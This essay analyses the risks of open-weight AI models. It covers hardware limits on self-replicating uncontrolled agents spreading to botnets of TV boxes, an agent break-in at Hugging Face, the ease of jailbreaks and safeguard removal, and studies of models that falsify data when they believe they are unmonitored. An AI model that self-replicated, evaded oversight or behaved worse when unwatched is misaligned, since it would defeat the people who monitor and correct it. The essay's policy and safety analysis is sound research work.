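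People who think misalignment risk is concentrated in frontier models can reasonably count such cases as misuse, which makes their claim look stronger, but the agents would be just as hard to stop. An estimate of the risk from open weights that includes only models with bad aims of their own will leave out what may be the most likely way for uncontrolled agents to get started.

### How far hardware limits the copies

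Large models are hard to hide. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and if each takes up four bits, the weights alone need:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An accelerator, the kind of chip that data centres use for AI, can hold 141 gigabytes in a recent model such as Nvidia's H200:

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9

One copy of the model needs ten accelerators, which leaves only about 10 gigabytes for the text it is working on. A useful copy would need more memory. Two H100s, which are older chips, cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, according to Air and colleagues. At that price, ten would cost $25 to $40 an hour, or roughly $220,000 to $350,000 a year.

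So a model like K3 could not spread through millions of home computers. An uncontrolled copy would have to run in a data centre, on rented machines or on hijacked ones whose owner would probably notice that ten expensive chips were busy. Sending the weights would take more than three hours even at a full gigabit per second.

The limit is more on how many copies can run than on whether any can. A company or a criminal group can rent ten accelerators without attracting attention. An agent that could earn or steal a few hundred thousand dollars a year could keep one copy running indefinitely, if nobody cut off its account. Shutting it down would require finding the account, which is much easier for a handful of copies than for thousands.

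Smaller models weaken the limit considerably. At four bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, around a hundredth of K3's size, and would fit on a good consumer graphics card. A single A100, another data-centre chip, runs it for $1 to $2 an hour. If consumer-sized models continue to match the frontier within about a year, a model as capable as today's leading ones will fit on a consumer card by late 2027. An escaped large model could also install a smaller one on machines that can't run its own weights. In the replication tests, the closed models did something similar by copying Qwen.

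Even television boxes can run a model, though very slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that the Anthropic team spread Google's Gemma4-26B over 15 Android boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced less than half a token (a word or part of one) per second. At that rate, a modest 1,000-token step in a plan would take over half an hour.

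A population of such copies could still grow large. The Kimwolf botnet hijacked more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this kind. At 15 boxes per copy, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies, which one original could produce in 17 doublings. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If each doubling took three days, the growth would take about seven weeks, provided the supply of vulnerable devices lasted and nobody reacted.

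People would probably react to a worm like this. Internet providers could detect large files passing between boxes that don't normally communicate, and could then quarantine the infected customers. The network would also have little computing power for its size, so it wouldn't do much thinking. Stanciuc reports that two million devices would have about the computing power of 40 H100s, roughly four times what a single copy of K3 needs. The worm might still be very hard to get rid of, because it has no central point to shut off and could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices.

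On servers with good chips, however, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests, while they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. The shortage of vulnerable servers would therefore limit the spread more than the speed of the response would.

### Which harms need a lead

To take over, a model would need a lead over everyone else, or something close to one, because it would have to beat people and any AI systems on their side. Uncontrolled agents running on open weights would struggle to get that lead. They could upgrade themselves whenever a developer published the weights of a better model, and in some of the replication tests agents chose on their own to download weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across. But this would only keep them level with the best open-weight model, so they would still trail the frontier by the usual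 lag. To overtake the frontier, they would have to do better AI research than the leading companies with far fewer chips, or steal a leading company's weights.

An uncontrolled AI agent can persist without being a frontier model. It only has to beat the defences of the worst-protected computers it can reach, and many owners are slow to install updates. Stronger models can reduce the number of vulnerable computers by finding flaws first, but someone still has to fix each device, including abandoned ones such as old television boxes. A trailing model could survive on these devices for years, as ordinary malware does, even while much better models existed elsewhere. The damage it did would depend on its skill and computing power, both of which are modest at present.

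A trailing model can also cause a large accident, even without escaping. If thousands of companies give the same open-weight model control of their payments or machinery, a fault in its training could cause failures at many of them at once. No developer can withdraw the model for all of them, so each company would have to switch it off itself, and the one with the weakest monitoring would probably be the last to do so.

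## Why the lag protects less against misuse

To take over the world, a model would have to beat everyone who opposed it, but a criminal usually has to beat only one victim. Someone who wants to break into a small firm's network needs a model that can do the job and will follow instructions. A stronger model that refuses to help is no use to them. Once open-weight models can do a particular criminal job, better closed models protect people only if somebody has used them to prepare.

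Suppose a closed model could do 90% of a criminal's tasks but refuses 95% of the requests, while an open-weight model could do only 50% of the tasks but refuses nothing. The criminal gets 4.5% of the work done with the closed model and 50% with the open-weight model. If the criminal finds a reliable way around the refusals, the closed model becomes the better tool. So which model is more useful to the criminal depends on how well the safeguards work and how skilled the criminal is.

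A person misusing a trailing model can also make up for some of its weaknesses, while an escaped model would have no such help. Working alone, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack, but a moderately skilled attacker might have got it past that step.

For some crimes, open-weight models have been good enough for years. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People can still use these models this way when better closed models exist.

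### How much the safeguards hold back

AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused only a few times, and it complied when the testers asked again.

The non-profit SaferAI compared an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with a closed one, Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

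The zero depends on which tasks SaferAI chose, because GLM-5.2 does have some safeguards. CAISI found that the model refuses some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models it was compared with. CAISI also found that it will help build software exploits. GLM-5.2's safeguards may resist trick prompts better than those of other Chinese open-weight models, but that matters only while Z.ai runs the model, since anyone who runs the weights themselves can get around them.

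Safeguards on closed models also fail. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak for every user at once, so criminals who rely on closed models must keep finding new ones. Criminals who download a model have to remove its safeguards only once.

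Casper and colleagues think developers of open-weight models can at most hope to make removing the safeguards too much trouble for most people. That would still help, because many would-be criminals have little skill or patience.

### Criminal use in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. By late September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

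On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with either cheap open models or model access bought from illegal resellers. The attackers were using software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences.

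Some criminals still get access to closed models through resellers. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used open-weight models and how many used resold access, so its findings can't show how many attacks developers would have prevented by withholding their weights.

The NCSC said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no ability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The software let them work quickly, search exhaustively and spend little. It also produced a lot of conspicuous activity, which makes the attacks easy to detect for now. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

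Benchmarks of the hardest hacking tasks are a poor measure of this kind of help, which depends more on price than on skill. AISI estimates that one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress than the other two, but it may be good enough for someone looking for a forgotten password on any of 10,000 badly run networks.

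### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about its marginal risk because they compare the model with different alternatives.

Moonshot, for example, tested how often various models could exploit real software flaws. The released version of its Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

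| Baseline | Baseline's score | Kimi K3.1 Pro's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open-weight model | 33.3% | +47.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | −4.7 points |
| K3.1 Pro trained without any removal of hacking material | 90.5% | −9.5 points |

The new model is a large step up from Kimi K3. It adds nothing on average over DeepSeek's model, though it may solve some tasks that DeepSeek's model can't. The last row instead measures how much Moonshot's precautions achieved.

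Moonshot itself prefers to judge marginal risk by comparison with closed models. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company says it doesn't want open-weight models to push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This doesn't show that the marginal risk is low, because closed models have safeguards that keep criminals from using them freely. The best closed model's ability therefore overstates what most criminals could already get. The three months matter more for defenders, who have had that time to use the stronger models to find and fix flaws.

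The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. Moonshot can't withdraw DeepSeek's model, so it can reasonably ask what its own release adds. A government that could set rules for every developer has less reason to treat the existing open-weight models as fixed, because it would be deciding about the whole series of releases. Each release may add very little to the last. But if every release made criminals 5% more effective, 15 releases would double their effectiveness, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

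### Testing the worst version of a model

OpenAI faced the same choice of baseline in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues objected to the usual practice of checking how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because attackers will modify the model. They therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss themselves.

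The researchers first removed the model's refusals by training it further with rewards for being helpful, which didn't make it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, using tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing allowed, and security exercises. They also gave the model tools and let it make repeated attempts, so that the results would be close to what a determined attacker could achieve.

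The resulting models were still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. In biology they were at most slightly better than the best existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

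This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, and using two baselines made it harder to get a reassuring result by choosing a convenient baseline. But OpenAI could test only the training methods it had in 2025, and it can't recall the weights it released. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month.

The comparison with o3 also became outdated within a year, as newer open-weight models matched much stronger closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was warning that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Only weeks earlier, he had opposed a ban on Chinese open models. The two positions are compatible, but they show how quickly a release that looks safe by comparison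 can stop being a guide to whether the next one is safe.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material instead of teaching it to refuse. This is attractive for open weights because an attacker then has no hidden ability to unlock and has to teach the model the missing material, which takes data and skill.

Filtering training data seems to work best in biology. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Removing a whole scientific field appears to protect more durably than removing a narrow topic or trying to filter out a general tendency, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. But filtering failed when OpenAI applied it to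 gpt-oss.

Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills, because finding a flaw is the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro is one of the few public tests of how far filtering can reduce hacking ability. The company noticed that the model got better at exploiting flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

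According to Maier, the test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on, and gave each model three attempts at every task. Removing the material lowered the success rate from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker can also make more than three attempts. If the attempts were independent, the released model would succeed about 94% of the time with five attempts, more often than the unfiltered model with three. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks may be beyond the model regardless of the number of attempts, but three is still a low limit for a criminal with a cheap model.

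The 81% is also the score of the model as Moonshot released it. Wallace and colleagues' method would measure how high the score goes after someone trains the model on hacking again, and that could well be above 90%. Still, Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both numbers, which let outsiders see how little the precaution achieved.

Unlike refusals, filtering also limits what a misaligned model can do. A model trained to refuse criminals' requests might still hack for reasons of its own, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A model that is bad at hacking would find it harder to escape, no matter who or what set its aim.

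Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's figures, the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk and gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. A staged release like this gives defenders some time, but it doesn't reduce what criminals can eventually do with the model.

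### Who the delay affects

How useful such time is depends on who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- The release-date lag is the capability lag as researchers usually measure it, from one model's release to another's.
- Substitution time is how long a particular person or group needs to get something good enough for their purpose. They might steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release.
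- Deployed harm or protection is what actually happens in the world. An attacker still has to choose and reach a target, and a defender has to test a fix and get people to install it.

Kimi K3 shows why the first two differ. Moonshot published its weights eleven days after launching the model on its own service, but recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators. A government could therefore use the weights almost at once, while a lone criminal would have to go through a company that hosts the model and might notice the abuse.

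Commey assumes that each kind of actor finds a substitute at a steady rate, λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. If a model would add an amount q to an actor's capability, the amount that publishing it today still adds t years from now is:

extra capability = q × e^(−λt)

The exponential is the chance that the actor still wouldn't have found a substitute by then. With Commey's illustrative rates and t set to one year, the formula gives:

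| Actor | Average wait for a substitute | Share of q that publishing adds after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | About 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | About 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Practically never find one | About 100% |

Withholding a model therefore does least to delay sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and well-funded gangs. If they find substitutes faster than hospitals and small software projects do, withholding can give them an advantage over those defenders. But publishing helps opportunistic attackers most, because they have hardly any other way to get the capability. This is also why removable safeguards can be worth having. They may put off many people who would give up at the first refusal, though they won't stop an intelligence agency.

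The same approach can estimate whether defenders will use a lead in time. Suppose they put a defence in place at rate μ and have τ years before the weights come out. The chance that they finish before the weights come out and before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey assumes that selected defenders take about five months on average. They would then have about a 60% chance of finishing in time with a six-month lead and a 42% chance with a three-month lead. An organisation that takes two years on average would have only an 18% chance with a six-month lead. Even with a much longer lead, well-prepared defenders' chance wouldn't exceed 72% if attackers have other ways to obtain the capability.

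Commey stresses that these numbers come from assumptions, not measurements. When he tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in about 44% of them and permanently restricting access in 18%. Restriction came out best in 2.5% of the combinations that assumed the least harm from opportunistic misuse and 38% of those that assumed the most. A wider range of assumptions raised its overall share to 32%. Which policy comes out best therefore depends heavily on how much damage unskilled attackers could do, which nobody has measured well. The percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right.

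### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights think broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei summarises the letter's other claims: open weights strengthen competition, give customers more control and make safeguards easier to develop. He agrees with much of this but not with the claims about safeguards and defenders.

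The defenders' best example is Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to analyse its break-in after closed models wouldn't help. The records covered more than 17,000 actions, including real attack commands, and the closed models' safeguards apparently couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reports that the company ran the open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and stolen passwords from leaving its systems. Safeguards that stop criminals can therefore also block the people responding to an attack, usually when they most need help.

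The case doesn't show that everyone needs access to the weights. Commey points out that responders could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines, or that a provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer restrictions. Either option would have helped Hugging Face but would do little for a small software project that isn't on anyone's list of trusted defenders, and such projects maintain a lot of the code that everyone else depends on. It is also unclear how much GLM-5.2 itself contributed, because nobody has compared the investigation with one using a closed model that answered the same requests.

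Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The NCSC's experience supports Papadatos in the short term. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to trust. A defender's agent could shut down a hospital by mistake, while an attacker loses little if its agent makes a mistake in someone else's network.

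In the long run, software gives defenders some advantages. They can examine their own code before they publish it, and one fix can protect every computer that installs it.

Biology may be different. Amodei's reply focuses on his fear that turning viruses into weapons will be much faster than defending against them. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. Unlike a software update, a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people dose by dose. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would help attackers much more than defenders, even if defenders outnumbered attackers a million to one.

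Amodei presents this as a possibility that testing should settle. Tests could show whether a model can help with the difficult steps of making a weapon, but they would reveal less about how quickly the world could respond, which depends more on factories, stockpiles and governments than on models. For the same reason, Hugging Face's experience is poor evidence about biology, and a good record of defence against hacking would be too.

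### Small disasters before large ones

Alexander accepts that open weights will probably help criminals but doesn't think people should put effort into banning them in advance. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly after one. Campaigning for early action therefore takes a great deal of political capital, and is worth it only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

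He thinks AI takeover meets this condition, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win. Hacking doesn't meet it, because if criminals use open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments will step in long before the internet stops working.

Alexander makes a similar argument about bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most such attacks fail, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack will be small, perhaps killing two people instead of one. He expects governments to then panic and ban open weights before anything much worse can happen.

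The median gives little reassurance here because nearly all the expected harm comes from rare attacks that kill very many people. A median of zero would stay at zero even if one attack in a hundred killed a million people.

Alexander's own counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Suppose that serious attempts happen once every two years on average, and that AI takes one year to go from slightly useful to extremely useful to attackers. If attempts occur at random, the chance of no attempt in that year is:

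e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

He replies that AI will probably make attempts more common as well as more deadly. If it raised the rate to two attempts a year, the chance of getting no warning would fall to e^(−2), or about 14%, which is a large improvement but still a serious risk. He also thinks that hacking alone will cause enough trouble to get governments' attention, so the warning wouldn't have to come from biology.

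The argument also depends on people realising that AI was involved. That would be harder with an open-weight model, since there might be no company with records to check, and a small attack could be mistaken for an ordinary crime.

A ban would also come too late for models already public. It might stop the release of a model that makes attackers a thousand times as effective, but only if nobody publishes one while governments are still investigating and arguing. Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to the much stronger K3.1 Pro in about three months.

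The rise in hacking since September is an early test of how governments react, and they have reacted mildly so far. Attackers using one of the AI hacking tools reportedly compromised the European Commission in October. The NCSC responded to the wider increase by advising organisations to improve their security, and the American government was still considering whether to require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Alexander's argument depends on a panic starting before the most dangerous models are published, and months of rising attacks haven't caused one. He could fairly answer that the damage hasn't been large enough yet.

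## Weighing misuse deaths against effects on takeover risk

Alexander judges misuse and takeover separately, so he doesn't have to decide how many misuse deaths a reduction in takeover risk would be worth. Greenblatt attempted that comparison in June 2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological and similar weapons. Greenblatt considered what would happen if anyone could download a model with that ability.

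He estimated that such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still thought publishing them would probably do more good than harm, because it would help researchers and the public reduce the risk of AI takeover, which he put at roughly 30%. He limited this conclusion to models too weak to speed up AI research much or to replicate by themselves.

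He still wouldn't advocate the releases, because the benefit was so uncertain and the deaths were "a large tax in blood". But he thought people whose main worry is takeover shouldn't campaign against them either, because the releases were probably good by those people's own priorities and open weights are popular enough that opposing them would do political damage. He would rather those people criticised companies for breaking their own safety policies or misleading the public about what their models can do.

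### Checking the 100,000

The estimate compares a world where such models are public with one where they are all closed and have good safeguards. Greenblatt put COVID's death toll at around 30 million, and thought open weights would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Taken literally, 0.1% gives a smaller number than his:

30 million × 0.1% = 30,000

To reach 100,000, the extra chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. A combination would also work, such as a 0.15% chance of a pandemic that kills 67 million on average. Greenblatt stresses that a few extremely deadly outcomes account for much of the risk, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, so an average above COVID's toll is plausible. But he doesn't show the calculation, and his stated inputs fit 30,000 or 50,000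 about as well as 100,000.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the AI policy research group GovAI, made a more careful estimate of a narrower risk: epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. He supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Without new precautions, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimate, and their own median was 8,000 deaths, excluding AI-aided virus discovery.

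The difference from Greenblatt's figure is smaller than it looks. Righetti's central figures are medians, but an expected-value argument like Greenblatt's requires the mean. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, which is so lopsided that the mean is much higher than the median. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (the estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low), the mean increase is about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

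Other forecasters have expected a larger rise in probability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. For that increase to add 100,000 deaths a year, the additional epidemics would have to kill about 8 million people each on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions for 2028 after seeing a controlled trial of how much language models help with laboratory work. They also thought that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

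So 100,000 is probably towards the high end of the range that people who have studied the problem find plausible. None of these other estimates is specifically about open weights. A reader of Greenblatt's post calculated that his figure would add about 4% to the average yearly death toll from epidemics since 1900, scaled to today's population.

Experience is unlikely to settle how large this risk is. Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, properly elicited, had already reached the dangerous level, and open-weight models have since passed o3 in general ability. The world may therefore already face the risk he described. But if that risk adds a 0.33% chance of a pandemic each year, there is a 97% chance that it will cause none in ten years.

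### The break-even point

Greenblatt expects about 20% of people to die from AI takeover and other AI-related causes, averaging over all the ways things could go. With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, and one year's misuse deaths are a tiny fraction of it:

100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion = 1/16,000

If publishing the models cuts the larger risk by one part in 16,000, it saves as many lives in expectation as it costs in a year. The 20% would have to fall only to about 19.999%. The required cut is larger for someone who expects fewer deaths from AI, or who counts several years of misuse:

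| Expected deaths from AI, as a share of humanity | 12,000 misuse deaths (Righetti, one year) | 100,000 (Greenblatt, one year) | 500,000 (Greenblatt, five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 133,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 2% | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 320 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 32 |

Even in the bottom right corner, a 3% cut would be enough. Anyone who also cares about future generations, or about people keeping control of their future, would accept an even smaller cut.

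A release that raised takeover risk by one part in 16,000 would do as much harm as the pandemics, so this argument for releasing the models is not as strong as it looks. Almost any effect on takeover risk would outweigh the misuse deaths, so the decision depends on whether a release raises or lowers that risk.

Suppose a release will change takeover risk by a tenth of a per cent, which is 1.6 million expected deaths, but nobody is sure in which direction. Someone who is 55% confident that it lowers the risk should expect it to save 160,000 lives on balance, more than the 100,000 deaths it causes through misuse. At 52% confidence, the expected saving is only 64,000 lives, and the release does more harm than good. It breaks even at just over 53% confidence. If the possible effect were a full per cent in either direction, it would break even at about 50.3%.

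Nobody can estimate the effects of publishing a model that precisely. Greenblatt says he won't fully justify his view of the net effect, since it depends on "tricky quantitative questions" about the value of extra safety research and public awareness. His conclusion is therefore much less secure than the break-even figure makes it look. The opposite conclusion is also less secure than it looks if it rests on a confident assumption that open weights speed up dangerous AI.

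### How a release could change takeover risk

Greenblatt thinks publishing weights lowers the risk mainly by helping people outside the companies do safety research and by showing the public what AI can do. He says public awareness also guards against people using AI to seize power.

The awareness effect is real but hard to control. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that R1's capability and efficiency shocked investors when DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. The release drew attention to how good and cheap the model was. A government that sees AI's power this way might regulate it or build it faster. The Hugging Face attack was a far clearer lesson about misaligned agents, and it came from closed models.

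Outside research can also increase the risk, because much of it makes AI more capable. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers that needed access to a model's weights. Some researchers used the weights to study how models work, but others used them to train a model further, compress it so that it takes fewer resources to run, or combine it with other models. Greenblatt thinks helping outsiders advance general capabilities is probably bad on balance.

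A large amount of research uses open-weight models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found that 44% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Most of these papers probably apply AI to other subjects, which shouldn't affect takeover risk much either way. Nobody seems to have measured how much the rest speed up the leading companies, which have far more computing power than any university.

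Weights can also reveal how a developer built its model. Anyone can read the architecture from the published files, and the probabilities a model gives to different texts may give clues about its training data. Greenblatt considers such a leak harmful if it exposes an important advance that the main competitors don't already know. He doesn't find this decisive, because most companies leak so much anyway. Such a leak should matter less for a trailing model than for a frontier one, because the leaders usually know the important methods already.

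Greenblatt's most speculative suggestion, made in a footnote, is that free models could slow AI down by taking revenue from the largest companies, leaving them less to invest. There is little sign of this so far. The leading companies' revenue has grown faster since R1 came out, though it might have grown faster still without competition from open weights.

### Do safety researchers use large open models?

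The research benefit is the easiest of these effects to check because researchers publish their work. Soon after Greenblatt's post, a commenter argued that he had overestimated this benefit. The commenter had looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models and found very little. Researchers mostly used small models, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 or Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ.

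If that is right, the world could have most of the research benefit without most of the danger. Small models will take longer to become useful to bioterrorists. Developers also lose less by removing biology from a small model's training data, since customers who care about biology would normally choose a larger model. A reply to the comment pointed out that researchers did use Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones.

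Studies from the following months mostly support the commenter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw or a secret so they can practise finding it. All 33 came from open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Miller and colleagues studied a sample ending in 2024, in which most models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, small enough to fit on one chip or a few.

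By 2026, researchers were using much larger models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) began with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then repeated an experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on insecure code until it misbehaved, then trained it on up to 43,000 examples of good behaviour. It seemed to recover on ordinary questions, and a developer who tested only those would have thought the repair had worked, but it still misbehaved when its instructions resembled the original coding task.

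*Propensities Please* (2026) used Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, to study whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching. The researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents that linked certain cues to being unmonitored, then gave it 15 tasks in which it could falsify or misrepresent data to reach a target. With the two most effective combinations of documents and cues, its rate of misbehaviour rose by 24 and 45 percentage points. Other combinations made little difference, and cues that didn't match the documents had only small effects, so the training apparently taught it a specific belief rather than a general habit of cheating. This kind of work could help researchers deal with models that behave well because they suspect a test, and it requires the freedom to fine-tune the model.

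Together with Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments on Kimi K2.5, these studies show that the commenter's observation is out of date. Hosted services that fine-tune large models for a fee have probably helped, since few academic groups own enough chips to do it themselves. But the same access also serves other purposes. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026), a study of scientific judgment, traced how Kimi K2.6's approach to a problem passes through its 61 layers. Understanding a model's internals that well may help people both oversee it and make it a better scientist.

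*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, covers 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. Of the 330 for which the models were known and relevant, about 90% used open models, 64% alongside closed models and 26% on their own. Only 13 of the 477 scored contributions (2.7%) depended on frontier capabilities or access for their main result. In interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, 86.5% of the work needed either no model or only a model behind the frontier.

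These numbers are approximate. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classification. When the author checked ten of its scores by hand, five differed by one level, though none of the ten involved the frontier-dependent category. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, where research that needs frontier models is most likely to happen.

Safety researchers therefore depend heavily on open weights, but mostly those of small or older models that are already public. A new and more dangerous release adds less than the nine-in-ten figure suggests, though it could still add enough to matter in Greenblatt's calculation. If all safety research outside the companies cuts takeover risk by 5%, and one new generation of large open-weight models makes that research 1% more effective, the extra cut is 0.05%. That is about 800,000 lives, or eight years of misuse deaths at Greenblatt's rate. But the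 benefit would disappear if the same models helped capability research enough to raise the risk by 0.05%.

### Could companies give researchers access instead?

Greenblatt says that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. In 2023, *Structured Access for Third Party Research* had already found that insufficient access often limited researchers' work, and proposed services that would let researchers fine-tune and inspect private models without receiving the weights.

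Companies have mostly not built arrangements that give outside researchers deeper access to closed models. Miller and colleagues found that researchers used these models almost entirely by sending them prompts and reading the answers, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep it that way. *Modelpedia* (2026), which catalogues findings from a large machine-learning conference, found almost no studies in which researchers had intervened on a closed model to see what changed. In July 2025 Anthropic was offering outside safety researchers free use of its models worth $1,000 or more, under its standard usage policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Greenblatt had been given an employee's level of access, so much better arrangements are possible, but they don't extend to hundreds of academic groups.

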